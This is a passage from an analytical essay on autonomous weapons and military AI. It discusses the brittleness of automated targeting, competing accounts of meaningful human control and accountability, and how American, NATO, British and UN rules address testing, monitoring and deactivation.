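Schraagen then distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that are often conflated. "Mission autonomy" covers what the weapon should do and within what limits, which people decide before activation. The name is confusing because this autonomy belongs to people. "Platform autonomy" covers what the weapon does by itself once activated. Schraagen uses the distinction to argue that a weapon can select and engage targets alone and still be under human control, since people set the limits within which it selects.

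The ship's gun fits this description well. Its crew choose the limits on speed and angle of approach, switch it on as a last resort, and can disable it while it runs. It may still fire at a friendly aircraft that matches the settings. But it covers a small area around the ship, so the crew have some chance of knowing which friendly aircraft are nearby.

Loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy are a harder case. Operators launch the Harpy into a general area, and nobody controls it after that. It flies a search pattern until it detects a radar that meets its criteria, then dives into the radar and destroys it. Schraagen considers it different from a guided missile only in degree, because people programmed its criteria too. But a guided missile is launched at a particular target that somebody chose, whereas the Harpy attacks whatever fits a description chosen before launch. A radar that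 the enemy moves to a hospital roof after the launch will still meet the criteria. Schraagen accepts that specifying only a general area and a class of target increases the risk to civilians and the chance of a false match.

Every weapon has limits of some kind, so calling a weapon's autonomy bounded does not show that it is safe. Limits protect against brittleness only if they keep the weapon to situations it can handle. Patriot's programmers set limits on what the system would classify as an anti-radiation missile, but a Tornado jet coming in to land fell within them.

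### Control spread across the targeting process

Schraagen's argument depends partly on research into how armed forces choose targets. In ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the Red Cross committee's law blog, Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. The pilot receives the target's coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. GPS guides the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

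If meaningful control requires the person who releases the weapon to understand the target independently, this ordinary strike by a crewed aircraft may not qualify. Article 36 has said that pressing a button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not enough. Just Security, a law and policy website, is more permissive in a similar case. It says a pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control even though all his information comes from sensors.

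Ekelhof thinks we should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the important decisions, instead of arguing about the pilot, because many people make those decisions at different stages. This describes a planned air strike far better than the idea of one person pulling a trigger. It is also a reason to be wary of strict rules about the operator. Schraagen cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argued in 2016 that requiring full awareness of the target area and a rapid way to abort would rule out whole classes of precision weapons and might increase civilian deaths.

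An organisation can spread control among many people and still fail. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The planners had used faulty maps, and their reviewers missed the mistake. As at Minab, several people took part in the decision, but apparently none of them checked the file against good independent evidence in time.

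### Certifying the weapon instead of relying on the operator

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses the embassy bombing to argue for "meaningful human certification" of weapons. She contrasts it with a 1994 accident over northern Iraq, in which human control at the moment of firing did not prevent an attack on friendly aircraft. American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this.

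Cummings argues that people make poor decisions when they are short of time, under stress and overloaded with information, and that their most useful control is therefore over decisions made in advance. She would have people certify that a target is legitimate and that the weapon can find and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. The manufacturer and the military buyer would have to prove the second claim by rigorous testing. She would also end American weapon makers' protection against liability for battlefield accidents.

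She would keep human operators for some weapons. In 2019 she thought that Tomahawk missiles met her standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that computer vision was too unreliable for moving or unexpected ones. She therefore thought people should keep identifying those targets until a machine was shown to do it better. This requirement gives developers a reason to measure how their weapons perform in hard conditions.

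The attack on the school at Minab shows a limit of certifying the weapon. Tomahawk missiles, which Cummings used as her example, hit the school, and there is no public evidence that they missed their assigned target. The error was in the other half of her scheme, the human decision that the target was legitimate. Cummings expected accountability for such errors to be "quite clear", but officials, Palantir and outside experts have disagreed about who or what was responsible at Minab.

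Certification also depends on what counts as "similar circumstances." Cummings admitted in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test AI-based systems for errors in unforeseen conditions.

### When no test foresaw the failure

Linda Eggert, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to the idea that human control before a weapon is activated is enough. In her chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, she imagines people programming a weapon to target enemy combatants. The weapon later selects one person instead of another, perhaps for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Human control over the programming does not establish control over that selection, or show that such control is unnecessary.

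Schraagen replies that such a weapon has not been tested properly. Testing and evaluation should have exposed any behavior that does not match the limits people set, and commanders should not use a weapon that behaves this way. He also points out that nobody could reasonably expect an operator to intervene when a ship has only seconds to defend itself. He asks why anyone would want control over the Harpy after launch unless they distrusted its criteria or its tests.

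People often have good reasons to distrust both. Schraagen himself writes in the same chapter that "surprise is continuous and ever-present". No test would expose a mismatch caused by a decoy introduced later, and Patriot's developers did not fully correct the misclassifications that tests had found. His reply therefore works for failures that testers could have found and commanders would have acted on, but not for the most dangerous failures of brittle automation.

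Limits set in advance can still reduce the harm from failures that nobody foresaw. Suppose a loitering munition would meet an unforeseen object matching its target description once in every 10,000 square-kilometre-hours of searching (area multiplied by time). Searching 100 square kilometres for four hours would lead to about four such encounters in every 100 flights, while searching 10 square kilometres for one hour would lead to about one in every 1,000. Commanders can therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 40 without predicting what the object will be.

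The smaller search will also find fewer real targets. The calculation assumes that unforeseen objects are spread evenly, but an enemy who knows where the munition will search can put decoys there. Even so, the calculation is a better defence of bounded autonomy than the claim that adequate testing would have found the problem.

Eggert is right that these limits do not make later control unnecessary. An operator may learn by radio of a change that no sensor on the weapon could detect, but may be no better prepared than the testers were for a failure nobody imagined. Eggert argues that human control does less than its supporters suppose, and that a person's ability to intervene may be incompatible with autonomy in weapons. If it is, people who insist on that ability are in effect arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons.

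In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses his own mistake to argue for human decision-making. In 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a battle. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but only people can judge intent and context in close ground combat. He expects autonomous weapons to do better in open ocean or structured airspace.

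His experience gives that conclusion only limited support, because a person with several sources of information made the wrong decision. The contrast with airspace is also too simple. The Tornado was flying where Ramos would expect a machine to do well, and Patriot still misclassified it as a missile. The frequency of unusual cases and the availability of evidence to recognise them probably matter more than whether the fighting is on the ground or in the air.

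### Who takes the blame?

Ramos told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. People often want a human in control so that someone is responsible for mistakes, even if a machine would make fewer of them, but making someone responsible for a mistake does not prevent it.

Wood defends the idea that people can control a machine by setting limits in advance, using the example of a smart thermostat that its owner can adjust only in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, and the thermostat cools the room to keep him comfortable, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition that cold could make worse. Wood says the thermostat was under its owner's control and the owner failed to consider his guest. The example supports holding a person responsible for what a machine does later. It is less useful for brittle automation, because this thermostat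 worked as intended. If it had misread the temperature in a way no test had revealed, its owner could not have prevented the problem by being more thoughtful.

Eggert suggests that the main moral purpose of human control is to turn a machine's wrongful harm into a human failure to prevent it. That is fair only if somebody had a real chance to intervene. Otherwise the nearest operator becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its designers. The reprimand recommended for the tactical director after the F/A-18 loss may be an example.

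The term should not excuse every operator. An operator who had clear evidence and enough time may deserve blame, even if the equipment was poor. Investigators need to establish what the operator could see, how long he had and what he had been trained to do.

Eggert argues that punishment requires individual fault, but that a state can owe victims compensation even if no person is morally responsible. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) proposes collective responsibility for harm that no single person caused, though its proposal would still prohibit weapons with nobody in or on the loop. Either approach would reduce the need to keep an operator in place just to have someone to blame.

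### Agency shared between people and machines

Bode thinks the usual debate separates people from machines too neatly. She describes agency, the ability to make choices and act, as distributed between them. Ekelhof also describes decisions as distributed, but mainly among people at different stages of targeting. Bode is concerned with how working with a machine changes those decisions, and she places human-machine arrangements along a spectrum according to how much room they leave for human judgement.

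This fits the pilot and nurse experiments, in which software influenced people who still made the final decision. It also fits a command post where several people use systems that each supply data to the next. Requiring someone to approve the result would leave most of that influence in place.

Bode wants armed forces to map where each arrangement lies on the spectrum and decide which ones are acceptable. Giving a machine more influence may do little harm when it sorts data, for example, but more when it nominates targets. Her proposal would be more useful with a way to measure influence, which experiments like the nursing study offer.

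### A system tested somewhere else

Schraagen describes a coalition commander who must decide whether to use an AI system that another country developed. She asks whether it has been thoroughly tested, and the experts say yes. Suppose that the system finds and attacks armoured vehicles, that its tests took place in dry, open country, and that she is fighting in snowy woodland. The positions would ask different things of her:

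| Position | What she should do |
|---|---|
| Operator control | Use it only if someone can examine each target and has time to stop the attack |
| Bounded autonomy | Restrict the area, the time and the types of target to conditions the tests covered |
| Control across the targeting process | Find out who checked the targets and the limits, and what evidence they used |
| Certification | Refuse it until the maker and the military buyer prove that it outperforms people in snowy woodland |
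| Eggert's objection | Do not treat limits set before launch as proof that nobody needs to be able to intervene afterwards |
| Distributed agency | Find out how its output changes her staff's decisions before letting it nominate targets |

Certification gives the commander the clearest answer about whether to use the system, but the tests could take longer than the battle. Bounded autonomy may also require her to wait, because no setting will keep the system within tested conditions if none of the tests resembled snowy woodland. Operator control would let her use it sooner, provided that her staff can check its targets against their own evidence.

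Schraagen says that nobody can tell a user whether to trust the experts without knowing exactly where and how she will use the system. He proposes a scale for rating how well developers have assessed an AI system's ethical risks, to use alongside the existing scale for technical readiness. Even with a high rating, she would still need to know which conditions the tests had left out.

She could begin by disabling the system's weapons and using it only to suggest where patrols or drones should look. Her staff could record what it found, missed and mislabelled in the snow. Her soldiers would face some risk that an effective automated weapon might have spared them, but she would gain evidence from the place where she has to fight. She would have to gather more whenever the enemy changed its vehicles or decoys.

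## What do military rules and principles require, and do they address brittleness?

Governments and alliances have issued guidance on where an AI system may operate, how to test it, what its users must know, and who answers for its mistakes. The guidance rarely mentions brittleness by name, though many of its requirements would help against it. Much of the guidance is voluntary.

The firmest rules come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. It binds states and individuals whatever technology they use and forbids indiscriminate attacks, but its drafters did not have AI in mind. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported in March 2026 that binding international standards specifically for autonomous weapons were "virtually non-existent". A defence ministry's directive binds the ministry's staff, but the ministry can rewrite it or grant exceptions. Principles and declarations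 are political promises, so a state that breaks one faces embarrassment at most.

### American rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Its interface must be clear to trained operators, show the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

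The requirement to test against countermeasures directly addresses brittleness, because an enemy looks for the conditions in which software fails. The requirement to stop or ask offers weaker protection, because a weapon can do either only if it can detect that it has reached a limit. In 2003, Patriot's software gave no sign that it might have misidentified the Tornado.

Senior officials must also review new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attack. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that description. If so, the kind of weapon with the best-documented history of brittle failure is exempt from senior review, though it must still be tested.

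In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for all its AI, including software that doesn't control weapons. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means the department gives each system explicit, well-defined uses and tests it for those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system.

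In 2021, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, turned these principles into practical questions for its own projects. Before development, a team has to define the task, choose a baseline for comparison, identify who is responsible for the mission and plan how to withdraw the system if it fails. After fielding, the team should keep checking that the task and the data still match those the system was designed for. This would be a good defence against brittleness, but the guidelines do not bind the rest of the Pentagon.

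The Pentagon's priorities shifted in January 2026, when Hegseth issued an AI strategy intended to get systems into use much faster. It called for the department to field leading commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of AI. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Thirty days may be enough to run automated tests on a new model, but it leaves little time for trials with crews.

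The strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09 or the 2020 principles, but both are department policy, so the new board could presumably waive parts of them for a particular project. It cannot waive IHL or the statute that requires operational tests before a major weapon goes into full production. Congress also requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. These legal protections suit a missile better than a software tool, which may never become a major weapons programme.

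### Britain, NATO and the voluntary declarations

NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, closely resemble the Pentagon's. They call for lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and less bias. Member states put these political commitments into effect through their own rules.

Britain has gone further with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. Its directive is mandatory within the ministry, covers AI from planning to use, and makes named senior officers responsible for overseeing it in the main parts of the organisation. A separate British policy, quoted in Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, opposes weapons that would operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their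 lifecycle".

Boardman and McNeish, who work at the ministry's research laboratory, explain what such involvement would take. They use six dimensions of control developed by a NATO research team:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change what the system does, either live or by setting limits beforehand;
- enough time to decide and act;
- an accurate understanding of the situation;
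- an understanding of the system's state and the quality of its information;
- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

Each is a matter of degree, and a crew can be strong on most but fail on one. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had the authority to stop a launch but apparently did not foresee what his order would do. A policy that required only that a person be able to intervene would not have addressed this problem.

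The two researchers, whose paper is not ministry policy, also want armed forces to reassess a system when they connect it to others, and to give staff a way to report mistakes and loss of control. Both proposals are sensible for brittle software, because a tool that works well on its own may feed bad data to the next one.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding. Like the NATO principles, it calls for well-defined uses, testing within those uses and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It goes further than those principles in calling on states to train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

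A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced further voluntary texts. The United States and China both supported a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries backed a more practical "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. The United States and China did not sign. Support fell as the texts became more specific, although a change of government in Washington probably explains some of the decline.

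### The UN talks

The most ambitious attempt at an international rule is under way within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (GGE) negotiated what an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) might contain. An advanced draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), deals with brittleness more directly than most military principles do. It would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires. A strict reading would keep a weapon out of any place where nobody knew how it would behave, but the draft does not specify how confident a commander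 must be, and a loose reading would permit use after any reasonable test.

The draft also sets out practical measures, but it introduces most of them with the word "should", whereas its prohibitions are firmly worded. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission through machine learning, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. They should also provide understandable interfaces, train operators in the weapon's limits, test it in realistic simulations and reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

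Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pressed for stronger wording. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, cautioned against testing based on "realistic simulations". By July 2026 a revised draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Variable conditions matter because a weapon can pass a realistic test in one landscape and fail in another. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a provision allowing only humans to change a weapon's target and mission parameters.

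The Red Cross supports a "two-tier" approach to autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026). It would prohibit those that are unpredictable or target people, and regulate the rest, including by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target but return to civilian use before the weapon strikes, while a tank is much less likely to change its status.

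This restriction would reduce the harm from brittleness because the software would need less information about the situation. It would not prevent all such harm, since software can still misclassify a lorry as a tank. The July draft had dropped the restriction and contained no ban on targeting people. The ICRC asked states to add both.

On 4 September the experts adopted a final version by consensus. Their chair called it "a monumental result" at a later meeting, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted.

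States also disagree about what they accepted. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood the text to create no new legal obligations, even where it used the word "must", and to set no new standard of human control. United Nations transcripts record this statement and the chair's explanation of which weapons the text covers. The text covers any system that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, whatever its designers intended. This includes weapons that pick their own targets within a class chosen by people, so a loitering munition like the Harpy would be covered. The text does not cover software that only recommends targets to a person.

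The United States had already objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that American delegates called it a new term and not a requirement of IHL, and wanted the group to spell out existing law and specific measures for following it. Specific measures would be clearer, since a commander can follow a limit on time and area more easily than an instruction to exercise appropriate control, but they would offer little protection if states remained free to ignore them.

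In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva had to decide what to do with the experts' work. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). On 21 November, after arguing through the night over a few words, the conference agreed to two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which it said 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

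Some observers want to move the negotiations elsewhere to escape the consensus rule. A treaty made that way could be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the main developers of these weapons might stay out.

### Advice on what happens after fielding

The National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force in 2022 paid more attention than most official texts do to how a system's performance changes in service. Performance can change because of concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between the data a system receives and the right answer. The committee gave the example of target-finding software trained on older images and then used in a new region. It found that the Pentagon had no process for regularly checking for drift or for telling operators how well an AI system suited the problem they faced.

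It recommended an AI maintenance workforce, like the crews who maintain aircraft. These specialists would look after the data, keep checking the model's accuracy and decide when to retrain it. Users would record strange or wrong behaviour in an incident repository, which staff would analyse routinely. The Air Force would also map which other work depended on each system, to see what else might go wrong if it failed.

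Software updates need similar care, because a small change to the code can have unexpected effects on users. The committee wanted user tests before each update, particularly one that changes what people see or how the system behaves. The tests would examine how easily users could notice unexpected behaviour and how quickly technical staff could block it. The committee also warned that training can never replace proper design and testing.

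Some of this was more a research plan than a set of instructions. An army could set up an incident repository immediately, but the committee listed finding an AI system's blind spots, and measuring and reducing drift, as problems that still needed study.

Schraagen likewise wants responsibility to cover a system's whole life instead of resting on its last user. He proposes rating ethical risks on a scale, called an ethical readiness level, that would let a buyer spot a technically mature weapon whose ethical risks nobody had examined.

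The scale could help buyers ask questions while designers can still change the system. But a rating would help against brittleness only if it stated the conditions it covered and lapsed when the system, the enemy or the location changed.

The main texts differ most in their requirements for testing and for monitoring after fielding:

| | Directive 3000.09 | NATO principles | Political Declaration | GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | National Academies |
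|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, within the Pentagon | No | No | No | No |
| Envelope of use | Limits on time, area and other conditions | Well-defined uses | Well-defined uses | Limits on targets, time, area and engagements | Limits made clear to users |
| Tests | Realistic, with enemy countermeasures | Within the defined uses | Within the defined uses | Realistic simulations | With users, at and beyond the system's limits |
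| Training | Required | Not specified | On limits and automation bias | On abilities and limits | Needed, but no substitute for design |
| Intervention | Clear procedures for switching off | Disengage or deactivate | Disengage or deactivate | Deactivate in time, or self-disable | Rapid fixes by technical staff |
| After fielding | New tests after changes | Testing throughout its life | Monitoring of systems that keep learning | Review of major changes, investigation of incidents | Drift checks, audits, incident repository |
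| Responsibility | Senior review of some weapons | Human responsibility in general | Senior oversight of the riskiest uses | A responsible chain of command | Specialist maintenance staff |

Testing a system only within its defined uses leaves a serious gap, because a tester could follow the NATO principles closely and never find out what a crew would do when the software encountered an unfamiliar decoy. Restricting the system to a narrow set of conditions helps only if somebody notices when it is operating outside them.

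The provisions for deactivation have a similar weakness, because they depend on people recognising misbehaviour in time. Only the National Academies recommend testing how well users can do this.

### A target classifier in a new theatre

A coalition has an image classifier that labels military vehicles for drone crews. In tests in open desert, 95 per cent of its labels were right. The coalition now wants to use it in snowy forest, against an enemy with different vehicles and good decoys. An analyst will confirm each label, and an officer will authorise any attack. Before the classifier is used there, the main texts would require or recommend the following:

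| Text | Does it apply? | What it would mean before use |
|---|---|---|
| IHL | Yes | Do everything feasible to verify that each target is lawful |
| Directive 3000.09 | If the classifier is part of an American weapon | Test it in realistic conditions, including the enemy's decoys |
| Pentagon and NATO principles | Yes, as policy | Define the new use and test the classifier within it |
| DIU guidelines | If it is a DIU project | Check that the task and data still match, and plan for withdrawal |
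| Political Declaration | If the state has endorsed it | Teach crews the classifier's limits and the risk of automation bias |
| GGE on LAWS draft | Not while a person must approve each attack | Nothing |
| National Academies | As advice | Check for drift, tell operators how far the desert results apply, and test with users |

British forces in the coalition would also have to follow JSP 936, whatever American rules allowed.

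If the coalition later let the drone attack without approval, the UN draft would then cover the drone, and the coalition would have to be able to anticipate and limit the drone's effects in the forest. Under Directive 3000.09, the new environment and targets could be different enough to require a new senior review, even if officials had approved the weapon for the desert.

So the arrangement with the analyst would face fewer rules, on the assumption that a person makes it safer. That assumption holds only if the analyst has independent evidence and time to study it. Directive 3000.09 might not apply if the classifier is a separate intelligence tool, like Maven, rather than part of a weapon. The school at Minab was hit after people approved a target, and stricter rules for autonomous weapons would not have covered the software involved.

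None of these texts sets a minimum accuracy for the classifier or a minimum number of forest images for the test, so the coalition would have to choose its own figures. It could, for instance, check 20 randomly chosen labels a day against independent evidence and suspend the classifier if four or more were wrong. If the error rate stayed at 5 per cent, this rule would lead to a needless suspension about one day in 63. If the forest raised the error rate to 25 per cent, the chance of suspension would be 77 per cent on the first day and 95 per cent within two days.

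This calculation is valid only if errors occur independently and the same decoys don't fool the people checking. A crew could also attack a wrong target before the first day's check was finished. Even so, 20 checks a day is a modest amount of work, and requiring them would make the general duty to monitor the system specific enough to follow.

### Do safeguards slow armies down too much?

The usual objection to such duties is that rivals will not wait. An army that spends a year testing a classifier may face an enemy that fielded a cruder one 11 months earlier and has been improving it since. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy is based on this reasoning and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfect AI. Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and that autonomous weapons had advantages that could reduce harm.

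Delay can kill people, as it did at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived a day too late. If every update needs months of approval, soldiers will keep using versions with known faults. Long tests can also become useless when the enemy changes its decoys every few weeks.

Unreliable systems often do not stay in use for long. The National Academies committee warned that neglecting users leads to systems that people reject or have to work around. It cited a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Its developers discovered the obstacles only in the field. In a more serious example, Patriot's second fratricide in 2003 led the Air Force to impose a rule that in effect took the system out of the war. The ICRC adds that clear rules would spare developers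 costly redesigns, though it is arguing for a treaty and gives no figures for the savings.

Either side could be right, depending on how long the tests take and how much they prevent. If testing delays a system by two months, and a serious accident would make commanders withdraw it for six, then testing increases the time the system is available only if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 33 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. A two-week test would need to lower it by only about 8 points. Counting the people killed in an accident would strengthen the case for testing, while counting those left unprotected during a delay would weaken it.

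This is a reason to run short tests on the conditions a unit is about to face, and to repeat them as those conditions change, rather than run one long test before fielding. The Pentagon's cuts to its testing office make that harder, because frequent tests need testers available at short notice.

A command can carry out some of the most useful duties within a day or two. It can name the officer who may suspend a system, start a log of the system's errors, and tell crews which conditions the tests left out.
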